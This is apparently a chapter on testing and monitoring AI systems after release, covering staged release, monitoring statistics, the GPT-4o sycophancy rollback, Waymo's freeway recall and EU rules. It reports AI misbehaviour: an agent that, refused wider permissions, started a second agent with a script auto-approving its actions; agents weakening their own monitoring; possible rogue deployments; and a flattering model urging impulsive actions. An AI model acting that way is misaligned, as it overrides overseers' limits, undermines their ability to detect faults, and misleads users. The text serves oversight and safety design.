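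The framework has two main levels. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It later concluded that Astra had reached that level, and released it broadly on 3 September with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026). Given suitable tools, Astra could find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, with little human direction. OpenAI released it less than four weeks after the first warning, so the case for the release depends on protections that had little time in real use.

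### Releasing in stages

A staged release lets a company learn from real use while exposing only some people to the system's mistakes. At each stage, the company decides whether to continue, stop or go back.

By the rule of three, it takes about 3/*p* uses to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure with rate *p* at least once. A one-in-a-million failure therefore takes about 3 million uses. If the assistant has 10 million uses a day at full release, a stage with 1% of them has 100,000 a day and needs 30 days:

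| Share of full use | Uses per day | Days for a 95% chance of one failure | Further failures if repair takes 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 300 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 30 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 3 | 5 |
| 100% | 10,000,000 | 0.3 | 50 |

A smaller release stage reduces the number of failures that happen while engineers find the cause of a fault and fix it, though revealing the fault still takes just as many uses. Staging is therefore most valuable when repair is slow or when a failure could spread.

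Thirty days is a long time for a product that changes every two weeks. The company can save time by increasing the share as its evidence grows. One day at 1% gives 100,000 uses. If none of them fails, the failure rate is unlikely to be above about 1 in 33,000, and the company can move to 10%. Three days at 10% give another 3 million uses. This takes four days instead of 30, and a one-in-a-million fault would cause about three failures on average if nobody caught it sooner.

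These figures are reliable only if early users resemble later ones and somebody notices each failure. Volunteers may be more patient or more skilled than other customers. Fraudsters may not bother with a product until it is widely available. Some harms also take time to appear, however many users there are. For example, if staff gradually stop checking an assistant's answers, four days of use won't reveal the problem.

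The company should also decide in advance what would make it pause, as Hsu recommended. Staging protects much less against an irreversible catastrophe. It lowers the chance of one on any given day, but the company would still learn of the fault only by causing the harm.

### A restricted release in 2026

A company can also choose its first users for what they can do, instead of picking a random 1%. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. In testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic judged that broad access could help attackers as well as defenders, so it released the model only to a small number of partners for cyber defence. Its safety policy did not require this restriction.

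Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among the partners, which could use the model to look for flaws in their own products. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

In June, Anthropic released a public version called Fable 5. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the updated version for vetted users, but a weaker model answers certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately made these safeguards cautious enough at launch that they would also divert some legitimate scientific and security work. The company expected this to happen less often as testing continued after the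 launch.

Anthropic sensibly started too strict and planned to loosen later, which left the recoverable errors to monitoring. A biologist who is wrongly blocked can complain, and Anthropic can loosen the safeguards, but if the safeguards wrongly let someone get help building a weapon, no later correction will undo it.

Unlike a 1% trial, the restricted stage was meant to give software makers time to repair their products. It could not show how often the public would misuse the model, because vetted security teams behave differently from criminals. It also let Anthropic keep monitoring and controlling the model's use. Anthropic still limits the stronger versions to vetted organisations and by default requires customers to let it retain their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Access to Mythos 5 stopped for a time, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations after the government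 approved.

### When the weights are public

Anthropic could suspend Mythos 5 because the model ran on servers that the company or its partners controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't do this, because anyone can download them, run the model privately and retrain it to remove its refusals. The developer can't see most of what people do with the copies, and it can't recall or update them. The number of days to detect and repair in the formula may therefore have no limit.

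METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, points out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a developer can stop outsiders from misusing a model by withdrawing public access. The stored weights remain a risk as long as someone might steal them. If the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer take the model back, just as it couldn't after a theft.

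Ordinary failures are less of a problem, because an airline that runs its own copy can still monitor its agent, correct its refunds and switch it off. It also doesn't depend on a supplier that might withdraw the model without warning. Wildavsky would have seen this as an advantage, because he wanted society to rely on a variety of technologies so that it could respond if one failed. But when misuse is deliberate, the people who could monitor the copy are the ones misusing it.

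A developer that offers the model on its own servers before publishing the weights will find ordinary faults, but it won't learn what people could do after removing the safeguards. Before publication, testers therefore need to remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do without them. If severe, irreversible harm remains possible, the developer can't leave it to monitoring.

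### When the model is already in use inside the company

Tests before public release can also come too late to prevent harm if they begin after the developer has started using the model internally. Developers often use a new model this way for weeks or months before they sell it. METR argued in January 2025 that outsiders could already be at risk during that time. Thieves could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research.

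METR still thinks testing before release is likely necessary. It wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest. It also calls for better security, internal monitoring, and public policies that explain how companies make these decisions.

In February 2026, Anthropic kept the first usable version of Claude Mythos Preview out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours so that a team could test it first. The team ran about a dozen assessments, including a replay of a week of real coding requests from Anthropic staff. They found no evidence that the model was coherently pursuing unwanted goals and recommended going ahead.

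The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, when employees used the model under monitoring. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one case, after an agent was refused wider permissions, it started a second agent and wrote a script to approve the second agent's actions automatically. Anthropic changed the model's training in response and judged the final version much improved, though not completely free of such tendencies.

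Anthropic gave several reasons for the misses. Its automated tests could not convincingly imitate very long sessions, and the small group of testers used the model in fewer ways than the whole staff did. The worst behaviour was also rare. Monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's outputs, and clearly dishonest acts in fewer than 2 in a million. By the rule of three, testers would need at least 1.5 million representative outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one clearly dishonest act.

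Internal use had in effect become the first stage of release. Monitoring did find the problems and lead to a better model, but it found them only after the model had begun to act on the company's own systems. Anthropic admitted that it had not known the level of risk when it allowed this. The damage was manageable this time, but with a more capable model there might be less opportunity to learn from problems after they occur.

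METR has since tried to assess this risk directly in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report concludes that these agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly resistant to the companies' countermeasures. METR expected this resistance to increase substantially within months. It plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for public releases, which suits a risk that exists before any release. However, the companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without anyone outside learning of it.

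### When the test itself can do harm

A realistic test of a dangerous ability may give the system a real chance to use it. In 2026, AI agents being tested acted on outside systems in ways their testers had not intended, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) and Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

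Testers therefore have to sort a test's possible failures before they run it, as a company does before a launch. They can give the agent a copy of a database instead of the real one, block its internet access unless the test requires it, and have someone ready to stop the run. They also need to monitor the test as it runs, because a review the next morning may come too late for anyone whose systems the agent has reached. OpenAI responded to its own incident by tightening network access and permissions across its research systems. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards.

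## Setting up monitoring that catches what the tests missed

The airline is relying on monitoring to catch rude replies and occasional wrong refunds, which makes sense only if somebody will notice them. Before the launch, it has to decide what to record, which conversations people will read, what software will flag, who will review the flags, what will prompt them to act, and how to add what they find to the next round of tests.

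It will find little agreed guidance. In 2025 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. From this material, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, derived six categories of monitoring. The last column here applies them to the airline:

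| Category | Question | Example for the airline's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of refunds that are correct |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Timeouts in the booking database |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Whether customers realise they can ask for a person |
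| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to trick the agent into paying |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether refunds meet consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether people who write poor English get smaller refunds |

Problems in the operational row are probably the easiest to monitor, because servers already record timeouts. Those in the last row are much harder, because no single conversation shows that one group of customers is getting less money.

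All six categories lack trusted methods. One workshop participant said it was often unclear "what exactly to monitor and how". Others did not know whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools, or what to do once a monitor found something odd. The NIST document lists these problems but does not solve them, so the airline has to work out much of the design itself.

### What to log

A good log lets someone reconstruct a failure and find everyone else it affected. In the double refund described earlier, the agent, the fraud filter and the payment service each behaved as designed, so an engineer reading only one system's records would find nothing wrong. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logs as a barrier to monitoring. The airline can reduce the problem by giving each conversation an identifier and attaching it to every request the conversation triggers.

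The log should also include the version of the model, its instructions, its tools and the refund rules. Without these, nobody can tell whether a fault began with Tuesday's update. The log should record what the tools did as well as what the agent told the customer, because an agent may announce a refund that it never issued. The airline also needs to link later evidence, such as a complaint or a disputed card payment, to the original conversation.

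The airline must also count ordinary uses so that it can calculate a failure rate. In discussing US crash reports for automated vehicles, Lin and colleagues show how easily incident counts mislead. Several reports may describe the same crash. Some companies also have better access to crash information than others, so a company can look more dangerous just because it detects more of its crashes. Similarly, if the airline adds a complaint button and complaints double, the agent may be no worse than before.

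Even careful logs cover only part of the system. The airline sees its own customers but not the inside of its supplier's model, and the supplier may not see what happened to a booking. Staff who use an AI service through a personal account leave no record with their employer.

### What to read at random

In a random audit, people read a random sample of conversations whether or not anyone has complained. The estimated failure rate therefore doesn't depend on which customers speak up. Participants in the NIST workshops warned that most people ignore pop-up surveys, or answer only when they are unhappy.

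Random audits work well for common failures. If a fault affects 1 use in 1,000, auditors who read 10,000 uses a day will see about ten cases. A person can also notice a kind of failure that nobody has defined, which a program that checks for known faults may miss.

Random audits are slow to find rare failures. Suppose a product has 100 million uses a day and fails seriously once in a million uses, which is 100 times a day. Auditors who read 10,000 random uses a day will take about 100 days on average to find one failure, and by then there will have been about 10,000. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they need about 300 days.

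Auditors can find failures sooner by concentrating on uses where failure is more likely. Suppose 1% of uses involve large payments, and these contain 90% of the serious failures. If the auditors take half of their 10,000 cases from this group, they will find a serious failure in a little over two days on average. To estimate the overall rate, they have to weight the results, because each large payment they read represents 200 uses and each of the other cases represents 19,800. The method depends on guessing correctly where the failures are, which is a good reason to keep reading cases from the other group.

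### What to flag automatically

A monitoring program can check every use of the system, but its alarms are hard to interpret because failures are rare. Two numbers describe how well the monitor works. Recall is the share of real failures it flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real failures.

If the same product has 100 failures among 100 million daily uses, a monitor with 90% recall flags 90 of them. If it also flags 0.1% of harmless uses, it raises about 100,000 false alarms a day. That is more than 1,000 false alarms for every real one, even though the monitor classifies 99.9% of harmless uses correctly. This is called the base-rate problem, and it arises because harmless uses vastly outnumber failures.

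A second, independent check of the same quality on everything the first one flagged would change the picture:

| | Real failures flagged | Harmless uses flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 90 | About 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Both checks agree | 81 | About 100 | 45% |

With both checks, the company misses nine more failures a day, but almost half of its alarms are correct. If the second check repeats just a tenth of the first one's false alarms, however, 10,000 false alarms remain and precision falls to 0.8%. Two language models probably won't make independent mistakes, since Kelly and colleagues found that different models tended to fail on the same prompts. A check that uses other evidence, such as whether money left the account, is more likely to make different mistakes.

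The first check is useful even by itself. About 1 in 1,100 of its alarms is a real failure, compared with 1 in a million uses overall, so someone reading alarms will find failures about 900 times faster than someone reading random conversations.

In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic published figures for a monitor in real use. After each reply, a short instruction prompts the model to assess whether the conversation may involve harm. The model returns the type of harm, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra compute because the system has already processed the conversation. For Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

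Across 100 million harmless conversations, a 1% rate would produce a million false alarms, so reviewers need the priority score to find the most serious cases first. They may never reach the rest. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, not recall of all real misuse, some of which may escape both. Still, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. A user who persuades a model to help with a fraud may also persuade it that the fraud is legitimate, so it makes sense that Anthropic uses self-assessment as one layer among several.

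OpenAI also monitors its agents in layers. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with automatic checks of a model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to a reviewing model, then to investigating agents and finally to people. This lets the system check everything while using more compute and staff time only on the cases that remain.

To measure a monitor's recall, the company needs to know about failures that the monitor missed. In the example, those are 10 uses out of nearly 100 million unflagged ones, so random auditing won't find them. Instead, the company can plant failures and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 90 out of 100, its recall on cases like these is probably between 82% and 95%. But planted cases come from failures that somebody already knows about, so recall on new kinds of failure may be much lower.

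### Testing for drift

Some problems appear as a gradual change across thousands of conversations, none of which looks alarming on its own. Hospitals have this problem with software that predicts disease, because patients, equipment and treatments change. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians often check such tools by hand and only occasionally. It cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

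Dolin and colleagues want hospitals to treat monitoring as a series of statistical tests. The first kind of test compares data from before and after release. Its starting assumption, the null hypothesis, is that both samples come from the same distribution. The tester measures the difference between the samples and rejects the assumption if it exceeds a limit chosen in advance. This limit determines how often the test raises an alarm when nothing has changed.

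The data can change in three ways. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same, as when a hospital starts seeing older patients. In label shift, the outcomes become more or less common, as flu does in winter. In concept drift, the correct answer for a given input changes, as it would if the airline adopted new refund rules. Customers might send the same messages as before, so a test on the messages alone would find no change, even though many of the agent's old answers would now be wrong.

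A change in the data may be harmless, so a second kind of test checks whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed tolerance. If *M*₀ is the accuracy before release, *M*₁ is the accuracy now and *τ* is the tolerance, the null hypothesis is

*M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ *τ*.

Suppose a tool's accuracy falls from 95% to 91% and the hospital tolerates a drop of 2 percentage points. With 1,000 checked cases from each period, the test would barely reject, at the usual 5% level, the null hypothesis that the true drop is within that tolerance. With 250 from each, chance could easily explain the excess over 2 points. Checked cases are often scarce because someone has to establish the right answer, and a final diagnosis may take months.

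The choice of limit involves a trade between false alarms and delay. Imagine that the airline samples 1,000 conversations a day and counts how many customers ask for a person. The average is 100, until an update makes the agent more confusing and raises it to 120:

| Raise an alarm at | False alarm about once every | Average time to notice the change |
|---|---|---|
| 116 requests | 19 days | 1.5 days |
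| 120 requests | 45 days | 1.9 days |
| 130 requests | 2 years | 5.6 days |

With a low limit, engineers find the problem sooner but have to investigate a false alarm every few weeks. This tradeoff gets worse as the airline tracks more measures. With 50 independent measures like this one, even the highest limit would give a false alarm about every two weeks.

More data makes it easier to detect a change quickly without frequent false alarms. With 4,000 conversations a day and a limit of 460 requests, the airline would notice the change in about 1.2 days and have a false alarm less than once in two years. It can also combine evidence from several days using a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. Each day, the airline adds any excess over 110 requests to a running total or subtracts any shortfall, never letting the total fall below zero. If it raises an alarm when the total passes 25, it will notice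 the change in about three days, with a false alarm roughly every two or three years. Dolin and colleagues mention earlier work that used these charts to track changes in the inputs to medical AI.

Their proposals cover predictive tools and deliberately leave out language models. Chatbots are harder to monitor this way, partly because their inputs aren't a fixed set of measurements. The airline can still test simple counts, such as refunds per 1,000 conversations, and treat an alarm as a reason to read the conversations.

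### Who reviews the alarms

If a person needs two minutes to review each alarm, the first check in the earlier example would require more than 400 people working eight hours a day. One person could review each day's alarms from the second check in about six hours. NIST's *New Report* lists the balance between automated monitoring and human checking as an open question, but most companies will decide it partly by budget.

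Reviewers who dismiss 1,000 false alarms in a row may dismiss a real one too. A manager can measure how often this happens by mixing planted failures into the queue, as engineers do to test the software. Sending cases to people who can judge them also helps. A refund clerk can recognise a wrong payment but probably not bad advice about flying after surgery. One workshop participant warned that organisations without enough AI experts could have blind spots in their monitoring and too much confidence in it.

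Reviewers also need some authority to pause the product themselves. If they have to persuade the manager who runs it first, a fault found at midnight will continue until morning. The airline could let any reviewer stop refunds for an hour and require a manager's approval for a longer stop.

### What triggers action

Hsu's advice to decide in advance when to pause applies here too. The airline might pause refunds automatically when payouts reach the nightly cap, return to the previous version if an audit of 2,500 cancellations finds ten wrong refunds, and stop the agent after a single leak of passport data. More serious harms should trigger action after fewer cases.

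A rollback, which means returning to an earlier version, is often the fastest repair because engineers don't have to understand a fault before removing it. It works only if the old version is still available and still works with the current database and tools, so the airline should practise rollbacks. A rollback doesn't help customers the fault has already harmed. For some faults, a smaller step is enough, such as changing the agent's instructions or removing one tool.

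### An update that users liked too much

In April 2025, OpenAI had to quickly change the model's instructions and roll back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

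The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before release, the automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests that decided releases measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and released the model.

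The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that ChatGPT had become excessively flattering and even supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder (2025), free users got the old version back first, and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday 29 April.

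The repair was fast, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By the harm formula, even a few days at that scale can do a lot of damage. Nobody knows how many people acted on bad encouragement during that time.

The trial missed this failure, which was common and easy to provoke, because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. With a hundred times as many users, it would have measured approval more precisely and still missed the flattery. OpenAI had used users' approval both to train the model and to judge it. Participants in the NIST workshops described the general problem as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people aim for it.

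The expert testers' unease turned out to be the best evidence available. But companies can't cancel a release every time someone has a vague worry, and no one reports how often such worries turn out to be unfounded. It would have been reasonable to delay the update for a few days and have the testers work out how to measure what felt "slightly off".

### Getting findings back into the tests

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned an early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

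The airline should add the failure to its test suite, along with variants, because an agent that resists one fraud may still fail against a reworded version. It should also search old logs for earlier cases to find out how long the problem went unnoticed and who needs a refund or an apology. Then it can work out why the scenario was missing from its list. If nobody had thought of customers posing as travel agents, the list may also be missing customers posing as staff.

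Like OpenAI's challenging prompts, a test suite built from past failures gives a poor estimate of how often the agent fails in use. To estimate that rate, the airline needs a fresh random sample of conversations, which it can also use to check its forecasts after release.

Other companies could learn from the same failure if they heard about it. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process for investigating and publishing cases where models behave in ways their developers did not intend, along with six initial reports. Rao and colleagues found that information sharing between companies was still immature. Incident databases use different criteria and rely heavily on news coverage, and companies have little incentive to report their own failures unless a law requires it. If 40 airlines use the same model, the first to discover a refund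 trick may have commercial reasons not to tell the others.

### Waymo and the closed lanes

Even after a company has acted on a failure, the failure may return, as Waymo discovered in 2026.

In late April 2026, a Waymo safety committee reviewed six incidents in which the company's robotaxis had driven past ramp closure signs and entered freeway construction zones. The cars had begun driving on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix the year before. The committee met again in May after the company identified seven more incidents, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (2026). Waymo then restricted freeway driving while engineers looked for the cause.

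Waymo explained in the recall report published by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), that the software had sometimes wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A second internal board reviewed the problem on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. The recall covered 3,871 driving systems, and NHTSA warned that the cars might continue through a closed zone at speed.

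Waymo's cars were back on freeways by November. On 5 November, three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and a video of it spread on social media. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that the department cited the restrictions and corrective actions that had followed similar incidents on 18 May.

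Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance. Freeway rides had been available in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The cars continued to drive on city streets. California's order will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

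Parts of the monitoring worked well. Waymo recorded cars entering closed zones as failures even when they hit nothing, so it could act before one hit a construction worker. It could also withdraw the cars from freeways and keep the rest of the service running. But it seems to have responded too slowly, because the committee had six incidents to consider in April and the restrictions came only after seven more. If the company had decided beforehand to leave freeways after, say, three such incidents, some of the later ones might not have happened.

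Knowing when to return was harder. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles help little, because very few of them can have involved a closed freeway lane. The relevant count is the number of closures the cars met. If they had been entering 1 closure in 200, then by the rule of three they would have to pass 600 closures without entering any to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. A simulator could supply the closures quickly, but its cones, lights and patrol cars might not resemble those on Route 101. Waymo could instead have put trained drivers back behind the wheel on freeways until the cars had met enough real closures.

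### Where monitoring fails

Close monitoring means reading what people write, and customers may tell an airline's agent about an illness or a divorce. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. Summaries of many conversations protect people's privacy better than full transcripts, but they hide the single conversation that explains a failure. Removing names may not be enough, since times and activities can still identify a person. Privacy promises to business customers can also prevent companies from sharing logs with one another.

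Deleting records quickly protects customers' privacy but destroys evidence of harms that emerge slowly. If the airline keeps conversations for only 30 days, it will have no record to check when a passenger complains three months later about medical advice. It could keep a small random sample for longer, with strict limits on access.

Cost also limits what a company can check. If an automatic check costs a tenth of a cent, running it on 100 million uses a day costs $100,000 a day. Checking a random 1% costs $1,000 a day, but the monitor cannot flag failures in the other 99%. Workshop participants said that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of the expense, and that developers have little reason to build it unless customers will pay.

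Other harms leave no trace in the logs. If the agent wrongly tells a passenger that it is safe to fly, the passenger may thank it, close the chat and fall ill in another country, leaving a record that looks like good service. The airline would have to contact a random sample of customers weeks later and ask what happened to find such cases. Some harms are too small and widely spread for any individual to report, such as slightly smaller refunds for thousands of people who write poor English. An analyst can find that pattern only by comparing groups, and the airline may not know which customers belong to which group.

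Finally, the monitor can stop working. A software update might break its connection to the log, and the resulting lack of alarms would look the same as a day without failures. Companies can detect this by planting a few known failures every day and checking that they raise alarms. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Companies should therefore keep monitors and logs where the agents have no permission to change them.

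Monitors that read a model's replies and written reasoning may also become less useful as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI has reported a similar decline in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic studies what happens inside a model, and now gives priority to monitors that inspect this internal activity directly. Anthropic already runs monitors in production based on tools that translate the activity into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

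## How regulators divide oversight between testing and monitoring

The airline can decide how much to test its agent and how closely to monitor it. Makers of aircraft and medicines have less choice, because regulators tell them what they must show before selling a product and what they must keep checking afterwards.

In December 2024, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI brought together independent experts from eight fields to compare these arrangements. It published their case studies in June 2025, including Judge's essay on bank stress tests. In civil aviation, medicines, medical devices and nuclear energy, regulators rely mainly on strict testing before use. This gives strong assurance of safety but is expensive and slow to adapt. In cybersecurity and bank stress testing, what is tested depends heavily on changing surroundings, so the results more often guide continuing oversight. Genome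 editing and nanoscience, like AI, are general-purpose technologies. Their risks are hard to judge until they have a particular use, because a nanoparticle in a medicine reaches people differently from one in a building material.

Microsoft sells AI products, so it has an interest in the answer. The team that made the comparison also shapes what the company tells governments about AI laws, according to Sullivan and Craig Deckard. Flexible rules for each use would suit a company whose models go into other firms' products, because those firms would do some of the testing. The conclusion may still be right, since nobody could have found the airline's double refund by testing the model alone.

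### Medicines and the missing follow-up

Companies often test a new medicine on a few thousand people before a regulator approves it. In a trial of 3,000 patients, a side effect that affects 1 patient in 10,000 would probably not appear, but it would harm about 100 of the next million patients. Regulators therefore also need doctors' reports and follow-up studies.

Doctors' reports are poor at detecting harm that looks like an ordinary illness. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a long trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many people who take painkillers for arthritis are at an age when heart attacks are common, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame the drug. Researchers needed a comparison group to detect the increase in risk.

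Some follow-up studies are a condition of approval. The FDA can give "accelerated approval" to a medicine for a serious disease on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, if the company agrees to run a later trial to confirm the benefit. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reviewed 278 drug applications approved this way. For 104 of them, the confirming trials were incomplete, and 35 of those, or about one in eight of all the approvals, had at least one trial past its planned completion date.

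The incentives explain much of this. Before approval, every month of delay costs the company a month of sales, so it has a strong reason to finish its trials. After approval, the medicine is already earning money, and a further trial can only confirm the approval or put it at risk. The regulator could withdraw the medicine, but patients may depend on it by then. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The drug did not work in a trial reported in 2019, but it stayed on the market until 2023.

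In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants a drug accelerated approval. This gives companies that want to sell a drug a reason to start the follow-up trial. An AI regulator could similarly allow a full release only after the company has shown that its monitoring catches planted failures.

### Software and the paid search for flaws

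Most software has reached buyers without any regulator testing it. Sellers had little reason to delay a release, because the first product on the market often won the customers, buyers could not judge its security, and licences usually excluded liability for damage. Once most computers were online, sellers could also fix flaws cheaply after the sale.

Two practices developed in place of approval. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a security flaw tells the company privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing the details. Google's Project Zero team, for example, normally allows 90 days. Without a deadline, the company could ignore the report. In a bug bounty, the company pays for such reports. Sullivan and Craig Deckard discuss the possibility that both practices became important because software was tested so little before sale.

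Bounties can be cheap. In 2016 the US Defense Department invited outsiders to attack some of its public websites. They found 138 valid flaws, and the programme cost about $150,000, or roughly $1,100 per flaw. Bounties also give people who find flaws a legal alternative to exploiting them or selling them to criminals. The airline could offer $500 for each new refund trick, which is less than the cost of two wrong $300 refunds.

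But a flaw still has to be fixed after it is found. In March 2017 the makers of a widely used web software package released a fix for a serious flaw. The credit agency Equifax failed to install it on one system, and starting in May attackers used the flaw to steal data on about 147 million people. An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers avoids this problem, because a fix reaches every user at once. But fixing a model is harder, because it has no faulty line of code that a programmer can correct.

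Bounties also attract people to harms that an outsider can demonstrate, such as the agent paying out to someone posing as a travel agent. But nobody outside the airline can see that thousands of people who write poor English get slightly smaller refunds.

### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires both testing and monitoring for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, education, access to essential services and law enforcement, and AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices.

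The provider of a high-risk system must test it before putting it on the market, using measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. The system must also keep logs, allow human oversight and resist attacks (EU AI Office, 2025). But the provider sets the thresholds, and for most sensitive purposes it also assesses its own compliance. Independent bodies assess many high-risk products and some biometric systems.

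After the sale, the provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs for as long as it is in use. The provider must also report serious incidents to a national authority within 15 days in most cases, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

On paper, the European Union now requires monitoring up to two years before it requires testing. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the testing rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive purposes and to 2 August 2028 for products, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay covers only the chapter of the Act that contains these rules. The duties to monitor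 systems and report incidents are in another chapter and began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*.

In practice the monitoring duties probably have little force yet. The rules that define a high-risk system are part of the delayed chapter, so a provider could argue that no system is high-risk until those rules apply. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template instead of the compulsory one in the original Act. National authorities gained their powers on 2 August 2026, but enforcement can begin only once each country has set up its authority (Data Protection Report, 2026).

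Older systems get a further exemption. If a company puts a hiring tool on the market in November 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to it unless the company later makes a significant change to its design, and the company can keep selling new copies. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption spares companies the cost of reworking old products, but it also gives them a reason to delay a redesign that monitoring shows they need. The meaning of "significant change" matters a great deal for a product that changes every two weeks. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises a similar term in the Act, "substantial modification", as unclear and left to the provider to interpret.

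The Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose, not by the harm a failure would do. The airline's agent is probably not high-risk, because customer service is not on the list of sensitive purposes. The airline must tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system, but the Act doesn't require it to test the agent's refunds. Giving bad advice about flying after surgery doesn't make the agent a medical device if the airline never intended it to give medical advice.

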